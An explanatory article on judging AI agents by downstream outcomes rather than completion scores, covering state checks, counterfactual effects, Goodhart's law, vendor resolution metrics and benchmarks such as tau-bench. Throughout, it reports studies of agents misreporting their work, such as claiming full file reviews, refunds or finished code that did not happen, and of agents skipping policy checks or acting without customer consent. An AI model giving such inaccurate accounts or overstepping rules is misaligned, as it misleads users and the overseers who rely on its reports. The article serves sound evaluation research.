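# Evaluating AI agents by their real-world outcomes

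## What task completion measures and what it misses

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that carries out requests by using tools to take actions, such as editing files, changing database records, sending messages or operating a website. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that feeds the model information, executes the actions it selects and keeps track of the results. Agents differ from ordinary chatbots by degree. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) counts a system as more of an agent the less supervision it needs and the more the model itself determines what happens next.

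Developers usually test agents on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a starting environment (such as a code repository or a copy of an airline's booking system) and a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. A grader, which may be a program, another language model or a person, applies the rule. A task counts as completed if the agent succeeded under this rule, as applied by the grader. The main score is usually the completion rate, which is the share of attempted tasks that the agent completed.

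Anthropic's 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent writes from the state it leaves behind. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the "outcome", as the guide uses the term, is whether a reservation exists in the database. A reservation doesn't guarantee what the traveller wanted, which was to be in Lisbon on Thursday. The downstream outcome is this intended effect in the world, and it usually becomes visible only after grading has finished.

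### Five questions about a finished task

A hypothetical example shows the gap between task completion and real-world outcomes. A company's support agent handles 10,000 billing conversations in a month and reports 8,000 as completed. The company's records confirm 7,200 of those. Of those 7,200 customers, 6,000 have their problem solved and don't contact the company again within 30 days. If human staff had handled the same conversations, 5,700 would have had that result.

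| Question | Conversations in the invented example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent say it finished? | 8,000 | 80% |
| Do the records confirm it? | 7,200 | 72% |
| Does the recipient accept the work? | no separate count | – |
| Does the intended effect follow? | 6,000 | 60% |
| Would it have followed anyway? | 5,700, with human staff | 57% |

The completion rate is 80% according to the agent's reports and 72% according to the records. The counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with the agent and what would have happened without it, is 300 customers, or 3 percentage points.

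An agent's own report is the weakest of this evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al. (2026) had twelve models review sets of files, all small enough for the model to take in at once. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not open every file, even though seeing one line unique to a file counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report misled the reader, more often by claiming a full review than by failing to mention the unopened files. The tests covered five file-review jobs, so the percentages are weak evidence about billing, but the agents produced these misleading reports without being pressured to lie or given broken tools.

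The 800 conversations that account for the gap between the agent's count and the records are false successes, in which the agent reported completion but the required change did not happen. A state check catches them by inspecting the records themselves. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) applied this idea to 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program had compared the final database with the required one. The agent had failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures its closing message claimed success. False successes were therefore 36% of failures and about 6% of all conversations, compared with 29% and 8% in the invented example.

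State checks can reject correct work and accept work that doesn't achieve its purpose. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. Anthropic traced much of the shortfall to ambiguous task descriptions and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a coding agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done". The agent had pushed them to a new branch in the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch in a contributor's copy, so the contributor received nothing.

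Work is accepted when the person it was done for decides to use it as delivered. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, builds evaluation around explicit acceptance criteria and recommends examining the deliverables, the state of the workspace and the way the agent worked, not just the final reply. Recipients care about things that correctness tests don't measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes output quality beyond correctness as crucial for using agents in production but hard to capture in a benchmark. Software maintainers reject some agent-written code that has passed its tests. A company may also object to how the agent did the work. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found breaches of procedure, such as skipped policy checks, in 27–78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had scored as successes.

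The support example has no separate count for acceptance because customers rarely sign off on anything. A dissatisfied customer writes again and so drops out of the count at the next step. Where a formal review exists, the reviewer decides at delivery, before anyone knows how well the work will hold up, and may approve polished work that later fails or reject sound work over its style.

Another 1,200 conversations count as successes by the records but not by the effect, because the agent did what it said and the problem persisted. It may, for example, have refunded one overcharge without correcting the wrong tariff that will cause the next. The measure of the effect is imperfect too. A customer who doesn't write again within 30 days may have given up, and one who writes about something unrelated counts as a failure. There is also a lag between an agent's action and the time when anyone can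 observe its outcome, which here is at least 30 days.

The last question is the hardest, because nobody observes the same conversation handled twice. The figure of 5,700 was made up for the example, but a real company would have to estimate it. If staff get the angry customers and the agent gets the rest, simply comparing their results will make the agent look better than it is. The standard remedy is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who or what gets the agent, so that on average the groups differ only in whether they got it. Researchers have run one in Kenyan clinics, with an AI assistant for clinicians. An A/B test is a randomised trial that a company runs on a product's live users to compare two versions.

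An agent's measured effect also depends on what it is compared with. The same support agent would have an effect of 40 points if the alternative were a help page that solved 2,000 of the cases. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define the utility of an AI system as a counterfactual change in what a person can achieve, U = C_after − C_before, where C is a list of measured abilities. They allow "before" to mean either the person's ability at an earlier date or the same person's unassisted ability at the same date. Only the second is strictly a counterfactual, because people also learn, forget and change jobs for reasons unrelated to the AI.

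This doesn't make a 3-point improvement a bad result. If the agent costs a tenth as much as the staff, the company might be happy with no improvement.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measure used in place of the outcome one cares about. Task completion is a proxy for an agent's real-world effect. Few people can check how good a proxy it is, because that requires both completion data and a trustworthy estimate of the effect.

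Job training offers a well-documented case from outside AI. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the United States judged local training centres by measures such as how many participants had a job when they left and what hourly wage they earned. At 16 centres, researchers also chose at random which accepted applicants could enter the programme. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) used that trial to estimate how much the programme had raised earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months in each of 43 overlapping subgroups. They then checked whether the subgroups with the best figures on leaving had gained the most.

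Exit measures were mostly poor predictors of gains. Among women, a subgroup whose average exit wage was a dollar higher gained about $578 less over 18 months, and exit wages accounted for only 8% of the variation in gains. Among men, some employment measures were higher in subgroups that gained more. The estimates are noisy (the $578 has a standard error of $304), so the evidence that exit measures predicted little is stronger than the evidence that higher measures went with smaller gains.

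Easy questions make a support agent look good, just as people who would have found jobs anyway make a training centre look good. Suppose the company starts sending the agent every request for a duplicate invoice, and the agent completes nearly all of them, as staff would have. The completion rate goes up, but the counterfactual effect stays at 300 customers, so the effect per conversation falls.

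The proxy becomes less reliable once people use it to guide their decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something. Goodhart's law is better known in a later form, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *'Improving ratings'* dealt with audit in British universities.

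*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which the link between a measure and its goal breaks, and a support agent's completion rate can fail in all four. If the company picks the best of twenty versions by completion rate, part of the winner's lead will come from luck and from grading errors in its favour, as happens with any imperfect measure (regressional). If the rate climbs far above its past range, the old relation between closing a conversation and solving a problem may not hold (extremal). If a manager has the software mark conversations as complete after ten minutes of silence, the rate rises though nothing has changed for the customer (causal). A vendor who earns a fee for each completed conversation has a strong incentive to look for such changes (adversarial).

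Suppose, in the example, that an update makes the agent issue a small credit whenever a customer disputes a charge. Reported completion rises from 80% to 88% (8,800 cases). Confirmed completion also rises, from 72% to 79% (7,900 cases), because the credits are real. But the wrong tariffs are still in place, so the number of customers whose problem is solved stays at 6,000, and the effect is still 3 points.

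Majka and El-Mhamdi work out some conditions under which optimising a proxy does not end this way. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a discrepancy, and examine how the average of G among cases where M exceeds a threshold m changes as m rises. If G and ξ follow normal distributions with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b, this average grows roughly as m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). For example, if the discrepancy is unrelated to the goal and has half its variance, raising the threshold by one point raises the average goal by about two-thirds of a point. They call this case benign because the average of G keeps rising even as the correlation between M and G among the selected cases falls towards zero.

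They also construct a harmful case in which the discrepancy has a heavy tail (extreme values occur far more often than under a normal distribution) and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Selecting for ever higher M then drives G to zero. A completion rate cannot exceed 100%, so these limits do not apply to it literally, but it is still worth looking for easy ways to score very high while solving nothing, such as writing "done" when the measure is the agent's own report.

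### The case for completion scores

Task completion is still worth measuring because the alternatives are slow and expensive. Anthropic notes that automated tests can run on every code change, across thousands of tasks, without affecting users, while an A/B test takes days or weeks to reach a reliable answer. In the example, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives a trial of about 4,200 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 57%. The last outcomes would then take another 30 days to arrive. Detecting a difference half as large would require about four times as many conversations.

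Developers also have many ideas to test, and most don't work. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang et al., 2020) reports that about two-thirds of the promising ideas tested at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft failed to improve the metric they were meant to improve. In heavily optimised products such as search engines, 80–90% failed. A team that had to wait a month for each result would test few of its ideas.

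Evaluators can reset a benchmark task to an identical state, which they cannot do with a real customer's request. This lets them compare two models on the same tasks with the same grader, and measure consistency by repeating tasks. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, which a single pass through live traffic would not show. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) is otherwise critical of benchmarks, but acknowledges that even saturated ones, where the best models have almost no room to improve, remain useful for measuring efficiency and reliability.

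The most persuasive argument for measuring completion, though, is that it isolates the agent's contribution. Whether a billing problem stays solved also depends on the invoicing software, the refund policy and the customer's patience, among other things. A payment system that fails for a week will lower the 30-day figure even if the agent works exactly as before. A randomised trial keeps such events from biasing the comparison, but its result is still specific to that agent in that company, and it gives an engineer few clues about what to repair. Kapoor and colleagues similarly distinguish model evaluation, which helps researchers learn which changes improve accuracy, from downstream evaluation, which helps buyers choose a system to build on. They show that a benchmark designed for researchers can mislead buyers, and there is no reason to expect an outcome trial designed for buyers to serve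 researchers any better.

Anthropic itself lists the main drawback of automated tests, which is that they can create false confidence when they do not match how people really use the product. This is mostly a problem when the agent passes. If the grader is sound, a state check needs only a database query to show that the agent never issued a refund and so did not help the customer who needed one. After a passed check, the company still has to wait out the 30 days and find out what its staff would have achieved.

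## Choosing the outcome and the comparison

A company can't measure whether its support agent "helps customers" until it has decided what counts as help, by when it should happen, and what to compare it with. A good first step is to write out the causal chain, the steps by which the agent's action should lead to the intended effect, and note how each step could fail. For the billing agent in the invented example, the chain might look like this.

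| Step | How it can break | Who can see it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds out why the bill is too high | It mistakes a wrong tariff for a one-off error | A billing specialist reviewing the case, the same day |
| It refunds the money and corrects the tariff | It reports a change that it never made | Anyone with access to the billing records, within minutes |
| The next invoice is right | Another system restores the old tariff | The billing department, at the next invoice |
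| The customer has no reason to write again | The invoice is right but the customer can't follow it | The support desk, over the following weeks |
| The customer stays with the company | A rival offers a lower price | The sales department, over several months |

The primary outcome is the one measure used to judge whether the agent worked. A measure taken early in the chain misses everything that breaks later, such as the 1,200 cases where the customer's records were in order but the problem persisted. A target for merged pull requests has the same weakness, because code is merged before anyone uses it. At the end of the chain, too many other causes affect the result. Suppose 2% of customers leave within three months when staff handle their complaints, and an unsolved problem makes leaving 5 percentage points more likely. An agent that solves 3 percentage points more problems would then cut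 departures by only 0.15 points. Detecting that would take about 130,000 conversations in each group, compared with 4,200 to detect the difference in solved problems. The fourth step, a solved problem and no further contact, is therefore a sensible primary outcome.

The time horizon should be long enough for the likely failures to show. Thirty days is a little short when invoices are monthly, because someone who complains the day after one arrives won't see the next for about a month, and then needs a few days to notice a mistake. A horizon of 45 days would catch most such cases, but it would add two weeks of waiting.

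The results also depend on the unit being measured. If a customer writes three times about one overcharge and goes quiet for a while after each answer, a company that counts conversations may record three successes, while one that counts customers records a single problem that took three attempts. Sometimes the unit has to be larger than a customer. When the agent takes the simple cases, staff keep the difficult ones and their average results fall, though nobody is working any worse, so the company has to look at the whole team's results. Effects on profit are measured for the whole firm, which makes each firm a single data point, so a convincing comparison needs many firms or a long history.

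The comparison should be whatever the company would do without the agent, and the measure has to mean the same thing with the agent as without it.

### Guardrail measures and other people's outcomes

A guardrail measure is one that must not get worse while the primary outcome improves. A limit on the average credit per conversation, for instance, would have exposed the update that led the agent to credit every disputed charge. Another possible guardrail is the time an unhappy customer needs to reach a person.

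Each guardrail needs a tolerance, such as a rise of at most 5% in credits. The whole range of effects compatible with the data should lie within that tolerance. Finding no statistically significant harm isn't enough, because a small trial will rarely detect any. The list of guardrails should also be short, because a company that checks ten independent guardrails, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong.

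Evaluators also have to decide whose outcomes count. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, a sales page from a company that builds customer-service agents, lists "a saved cancellation" among the outcomes a client might pay for. But the customer had wanted to leave. Some of these customers stay because they are glad of a better offer, and others because they run out of patience. The company could tell them apart by asking them a month later or by checking whether they cancel anyway.

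An agent can also affect people who never appear in the conversation. If a marketplace's agent refunds buyers with money taken from sellers, it may solve buyers' problems at the expense of sellers who did nothing wrong. It is reasonable to base the primary outcome on the people the service is for and to protect everyone else with guardrails, such as a limit on the number of sellers who successfully appeal. Someone still has to decide how much harm to sellers is tolerable, because that can't be determined by measurement.

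Evaluators should write down all these choices before anyone sees the results. If an agent has no effect and its developers look at five independent measures, they have about a 23% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. If they find one, they will be tempted to decide afterwards that this measure was the one that mattered.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply this discipline to agents that audit patient records, for example to establish whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They define a successful audit in advance and use one set of cases to choose the cheapest rule for sending doubtful audits to a clinician. They then freeze the rule and test it on separate cases. They evaluate the agent together with its human reviewers, and this affects the comparison between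 models. Two models with almost the same accuracy on their own (72.8% and 72.5%) needed clinicians to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases respectively to qualify at a target of 76%. The study measures whether the verdict is correct and does not measure whether patients fare better because of the audit.

### What vendors count as a resolved case

Several vendors of support agents now charge per resolved case, so they have to publish what "resolved" means. Zendesk, one of these vendors, complains that the definition "varies wildly" across the market.

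The software company Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for its support agent, Fin. One kind of outcome is a resolution, which Intercom assumes if the customer writes nothing for 24 hours after Fin gives an answer. Intercom therefore charges even when a customer leaves in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. It doesn't charge if the customer goes silent after Fin asks a clarifying question, and it cancels the charge for a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

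Two other vendors wait 72 hours before counting a case as handled by the agent. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, a conversation is resolved if the agent has shared a source or performed an action and the visitor triggers no handoff to a person within 72 hours of their last message. The conversation still counts as resolved if an employee steps in unasked or a complaint arrives after the 72 hours. Gorgias, which sells helpdesk software, counts a case as automated if the customer needs no human within 72 hours.

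Zendesk, Ada and Atlassian use a judge, a language model that assesses the conversation. In Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, the judge checks that the agent satisfied the request. Ada's *Resolution rate optimization* requires the agent's help to be relevant, accurate and safe, with no handoff. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer, no handoff and the judge's approval. Atlassian's agent is free for now, but the company plans to charge per resolution. A judge can detect an irrelevant answer, but it can't determine from the text alone whether a refund arrived.

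None of the six vendors requires customers to confirm that their problem was solved, which is sensible because requiring confirmation could leave many solved problems uncounted. If only 2,500 customers in the example wrote back to say thank you, the count would miss at least 3,500 of the 6,000 solved problems.

More invented figures show how far the rules differ. In 2,000 of the 8,000 cases that the agent reported as completed, the problem was not solved or the customer made contact again within the month. Suppose that 400 of those customers ask for a person in the same conversation within three days, 300 return to that conversation later, 700 telephone or open a new conversation later in the month, and 600 give up. Suppose also that a judge rejects 500 of the cases that pass the 72-hour rule, 400 of them correctly. In 1,500 of the 2,000 cases that the agent did not report as completed, the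 customer asked for a person. In the other 500, the agent recorded the details and passed them to the billing team, as the company had set it up to do.

| Rule | Successes | Share of 10,000 | Of these, without the intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for a person within 72 hours (HubSpot, Gorgias) | 7,600 | 76% | 1,600 |
| Thanks or silence, unless the customer returns to the same conversation (Fin's resolutions) | 7,300 | 73% | 1,300 |
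| The 72-hour rule plus a judge's approval (close to Zendesk's rule) | 7,100 | 71% | 1,200 |
| Problem solved and no contact for 30 days | 6,000 | 60% | 0 |

A rule based on silence counts the 600 customers who gave up as successes, along with the satisfied ones. The 700 who phoned or started a new conversation also count as successes for Fin, because only a return to the same conversation cancels the charge.

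The number of charges can be higher still. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* lists planned handoffs as a separate billable outcome, also at $0.99, so Intercom would also bill for the 500 cases passed to the billing team, bringing the total to 7,800 charges. With HubSpot, a customer who replies to an email thread after the 72 hours reopens the case, and HubSpot charges again if it is resolved a second time. If all 300 customers who returned late did this and then did not write again, the company would pay for 7,900 resolutions of 7,600 conversations.

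A vendor can also change the reported rate without changing the agent. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that its rate now includes "contained" resolutions, which the agent handled without human involvement. Until May 2026 the rate covered only "verified" resolutions, which also showed signs that the customer was satisfied. In Zendesk's example, the change would raise the rate from 71% to 76%. Zendesk still bills only for verified resolutions, and it is reclassifying up to two years of past conversations so that the figures stay comparable.

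Ada began introducing a revised assessment on November 10, 2026, and warns that rates may rise or fall as a result. It does not reclassify earlier conversations, so a difference between a company's October and December rates may partly reflect the change in assessment. The formula in Ada's *Performance reports* also leaves out of the denominator any conversation in which nobody asked for help. If 500 of the 10,000 conversations had been spam, 7,100 resolutions would give a rate of 75% instead of 71%.

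Resolution rates can't be used to compare the agent with staff. A case generally counts as resolved only if no person had to take over, so human staff would score zero. The company needs a test that both could pass, such as whether the next invoice is correct and the customer doesn't contact the company again.

### Paying by the outcome

The argument for outcome-based pricing is that it gives the vendor a reason to improve the agent. Sierra argues that its incentives are aligned with its clients' because it earns money only when it completes a task for them. This argument has some merit, since a vendor that charges per conversation earns as much from a useless answer as from a good one.

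But the vendor's income depends on how many cases *count* as resolved. In the example, a vendor charging Fin's price could earn another $495 a month by improving its product enough to solve 500 more problems, or simply by editing a help page to drop the judge. It could also make the option to reach a human harder to find. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes the extreme case in a simple model of an employer and an agent. If the employer pays a bonus based on the agent's unverified report, the agent always reports success and makes no effort, because effort would lower its net payoff without raising the payment. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a contract rewards long answers and the provider tunes its model to write longer answers of the same quality.

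None of this proves that any vendor chose its definition in bad faith, and vendors also face pressure to define outcomes fairly. Buyers can leave, and Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation*, itself a piece of marketing, warns them that sloppy definitions inflate the figures. Buyers have an incentive to cheat too. If any message from staff cancelled the charge, a company could have staff add a line to every conversation, which may be why neither Intercom nor HubSpot lets a staff message alone cancel it. The rule is easy to get wrong. Intercom said at an event that a colleague's reply would prevent the charge, then had to retract the statement in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a forum thread started by a customer, bosbeest.

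Decagon, which sells support agents priced per conversation or per resolution, reports that most of its clients prefer to pay per conversation, partly because it is unclear whether an issue counts as resolved when a frustrated customer stops responding.

A contract can also make the provider pay for its mistakes. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) models this for work that an AI has already produced, using a hypothetical inspection that estimates how likely each piece is to be correct. When the provider bills for tokens (the units of text a model processes), the firm receives 38.3 correct and 61.3 defective pieces. When the provider is paid by outcome and is liable for damage, it holds back doubtful work, and the firm receives 19.4 correct and 2.9 defective pieces. The firm then makes a small gain instead of a loss, but gets only about half as much correct work. Nobody has yet observed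 the full contract in use.

A buyer can find out what it is paying for without settling the definition. It can check a random sample of 400 billed cases at the end of its own time horizon. In the example, about 82% of Fin's 7,300 resolutions would be solved problems, and the sample would estimate that share to within about four percentage points.

### The eleven-measure white paper

*Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the AI company Writer, proposes eleven standard measures for agents in any field. Most of them describe how the agent works: its autonomy, speed, use of resources, choice of tools, collaboration, recovery from errors, reliability over long chains of steps and ability to learn from a few examples. The goal completion rate measures task completion, and the outcome alignment score is an evaluator's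 rating of the output. The paper presents all eleven as outcome-based, but only "business impact efficiency", the business value delivered divided by the agent's operating cost, involves a downstream outcome.

Some of the formulas would give the wrong agent a higher score. The measure of resilience divides the number of tasks in which the agent recovered from an error by the number of all multi-step tasks, so an agent that never makes an error scores zero. The autonomy index falls with every human intervention, including required approvals, so an agent that skips an approval scores higher than one that waits for it. Because business impact is a ratio, an agent that saves $100 at a cost of $1 scores higher than one that saves $15,000 at a cost of $300.

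AlShikh and colleagues report results for 3,000 tasks divided equally among four agent designs. A "hybrid" design completed 88.8% of its tasks, against 79.3% for the weakest design. These results are not evidence about real agents, because no agent attempted the tasks. For each design, they assigned an average and a spread to every measure, drawing on the literature and expert advice, then adjusted for the difficulty of the field and generated random results. They also simulated the human ratings. The ranking therefore mostly reflects their assumptions, and a significance test on such data shows little except that the sample was large. They acknowledge that the data are synthetic and call for validation with real agents, but they also advise practitioners on which design to choose.

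The framework doesn't include any observation of an effect. An outcome measure needs someone to observe the effect, a date for the observation and a comparison. The white paper's example of business impact is a healthcare agent that saves $15,000 in processing costs for $300 of computing, which gives a score of 50. To use that number, a hospital would need to know whether its finance department found the saving in the accounts or the vendor estimated it from minutes per claim. It would also need to know what period the saving covers, since claims processed wrongly in March may come back on appeal in June. Finally, it would need an estimate of what the same claims would have cost without the agent.

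## Checking that the agent did what it reports

Evaluators can't measure what a refund achieved until they know that the agent issued it. They can find out with a state check, which inspects the records instead of the agent's message. They usually run state checks on a copy of the real system, where a mistake costs nobody money. A test of the billing agent in the invented example could go as follows.

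1. Evaluators load a copy of the billing system with fictitious customers, one of whom has paid $30 too much because she is on the wrong tariff.
2. They save the starting state, meaning every account, invoice and payment in the copy.
3. A language model plays the customer and complains about the bill. The agent asks questions, looks up records and makes changes until the conversation ends.
4. A program compares the final state with the goal, which is a $30 refund to the customer's card and the correct tariff on her account.
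5. The program also lists every other change since the start. If the agent refunded her twice or altered someone else's account, it fails the test even though she got what she wanted.

### From tau-bench to CRMAgentBench

Much of the current work on customer-service agents builds on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she will take whichever saves her more, and she wants to be told both amounts. The agent succeeds if it returns the bottle, makes no other change to the database, and includes the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. The score is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so a correct return with a wrong figure scores zero.

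Comparing the whole database with a target automatically catches unwanted changes, but it is fair only if each task has exactly one acceptable final state. If the customer doesn't mind which card receives the refund, an agent that picks a different card from the one in the target fails even though it made no mistake. To find such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined the tasks that the agent rarely or never solved.

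A successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), lets the simulated customer act as well. For example, a customer whose phone has no data connection must switch off airplane mode herself, and the agent has to talk her through it. Barres and colleagues assembled these tasks from small functions that create a fault, repair it and test whether the repair worked. A program confirmed that every task passes once all the repairs are in place and not before. The grader tests only listed conditions, such as whether the phone has service. It accepts any sequence of steps that meets them, but it would miss an unnecessary change to the customer's phone plan unless one of the conditions covered it.

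Models now solve nearly all of these tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telephone tasks in 2025, and Claude Fable 5 solved 99.4% on a Japanese version of the benchmark, which Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) present in *J-tau*.

Salesforce's CRMAgentBench, which tests agents on customer records, appointments and marketing campaigns, ran into the same problem when the leading models all scored close to 100%. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* describes a tier of harder tasks added in response, on which the best model's score fell from 96% to 66%. One of these tasks requires the agent to retrieve a marketing campaign's returns without being given the campaign's identifier. The agent has to look up the identifier first, and the grader checks that it took the steps in that order. There is no partial credit, so an agent fails a task if it uses a forbidden tool or changes a record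 it should have left alone, even when the requested change is correct.

All-or-nothing grading matters more as tasks get longer. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) linked business activities into 1,050 tasks of increasing length and had five models attempt each one. They checked the final state to see whether the model had met each local goal and whether it had completed the whole task. On the longest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of the local goals but completed none of the tasks. The partial score helps an engineer find the broken step, but a finance department can't close its books until the whole reconciliation is done.

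### Success on every run

A company also needs to know whether an agent that handled a request correctly today will do so tomorrow. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at a task. If evaluators run each task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

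where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It suits work where someone can pick out the good attempt, such as searching for a proof, but a customer gets only one attempt.

Suppose evaluators run the billing agent eight times on each of four tasks.

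| Task | Successes in 8 runs | At least one success in 4 (pass@4) | Success in all 4 (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate invoice | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Late fee | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong tariff | 6 | 100% | 21% |
| Disputed contract | 2 | 79% | 0% |
| Average | 6 (75%) | 95% | 55% |

For the wrong tariff, C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70, or 21%. The same agent scores 95%, 75% or 55%, depending on the measure. An agent that succeeded 75% of the time on every task would have a pass^4 of only 32%, because it could fail on any task. The agent in the table is easier to use safely, because the company can send tariff and contract disputes to staff.

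Evaluators should run each task well over k times. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has about a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, but if evaluators run it only ten times and see one failure, the formula estimates that chance as zero. In the original tau-bench experiments, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. The repeated runs of each task used the same customer and request, with only the wording varied, so they provide little evidence of consistency across different customers.

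### How often agents report false success

Advani found that 36% of failures on tau²-bench were false successes, but the share varied widely between domains and models. It was 45% for the airline tasks, about 47% for the shop tasks and 3% for the telephone tasks, where the customer can see whether the phone works. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false reports, but the evidence is one such domain and 15 cases, so other differences between the domains could explain the lower share. Between models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to conclude in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking.

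These figures rely on a search for phrases such as "has been refunded", which Advani used to classify the closing messages. People who read 200 of the messages agreed with the classification in 91.5% of cases. Advani also used a second benchmark, AppWorld, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so their reports need no interpretation. Of 1,879 failed runs, 1,425 (76%) were labelled "success". That percentage is a poor guide to current agents, because the models were older and the count leaves out agents that stopped without recording anything. But the result does confirm that the problem isn't an artefact of the phrase search.

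Coding agents often infer too much from a partial result. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 69% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had accomplished. One agent was asked to replace text boxes with a drop-down list. It changed one form, saw the program build without errors, and reported that all changes were in place. Other controls on the same page still had text boxes.

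Some agents make the opposite mistake and fail to report a task they have completed. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested models that control a simulated body. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs but never reported it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around.

Advani tested whether five language models could catch false reports by reading the transcript, using several sets of instructions. Given one false success and one real success, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Telling the judge exactly what the task required didn't help. A simple statistical classifier based on word pairs scored about 83% on tasks it had not seen. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%.

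The judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the classifier relies on how agents happen to write, a weakness that better judges won't fix. Its accuracy fell below 70% when Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or vice versa.

The information available to a judge may matter more than the judge's capability. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a judge accepted 40% of the changes that had made an agent's work worse. On another task, where the transcript showed how many requirements the work met, the same judge correctly rejected unproductive changes. A company should therefore query its billing records when it can, and use text-based detectors only when it can't.

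### What users believe before and after seeing the records

Customers rarely inspect a database, so their satisfaction may depend on what the agent tells them. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users. It used 74 tasks from existing benchmarks, including 38 searches on live websites and 36 actions on replicas of real sites, such as sending an email or booking a stay. A language model played 44 people, including experts, retirees and students, and rewrote each request as that person might phrase it. When the agent delivered its result, the model rated its satisfaction. For the actions, the model gave a second rating after seeing what had changed on the site.

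In 56% of 800 action runs that failed the state check, the simulated user believed at delivery that the agent had done the task. After the users saw the changes, that share fell to 27%. A satisfaction survey sent at the end of a conversation would have missed many of the failures.

Some of the users who remained content were right, and the state check was wrong because it tested for the goal of the original request instead of what these users had asked for. One user asked to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer. The agent stopped before sending it and got five out of five for satisfaction, but it failed the task because the original instruction was to send the offer. Of the 343 action runs that scored worse than the same model had on the original request, 138 ended with a stop that the user had asked for.

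Agents also sometimes completed a task without earning the user's top rating. When they fully completed a rewritten request, the user gave the top rating in 62.7% of cases, compared with 84.1% for requests in their original wording.

GPT-5.6 Terra simulated all these users, so the percentages reflect its judgement and may not carry over to people. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues replaced tau-bench's simulated customers with 451 people. The simulated customers were more polite and verbose than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. The fall from 56% to 27% is more informative than either figure alone, because the same simulated users made both judgements.

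### Correct records and broken rules

An agent can break the company's rules and still leave the right records. Yao and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit consent. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often this happens by running GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times each on every tau-bench task. A successful run counted as clean only if the agent also followed the rules, described them correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

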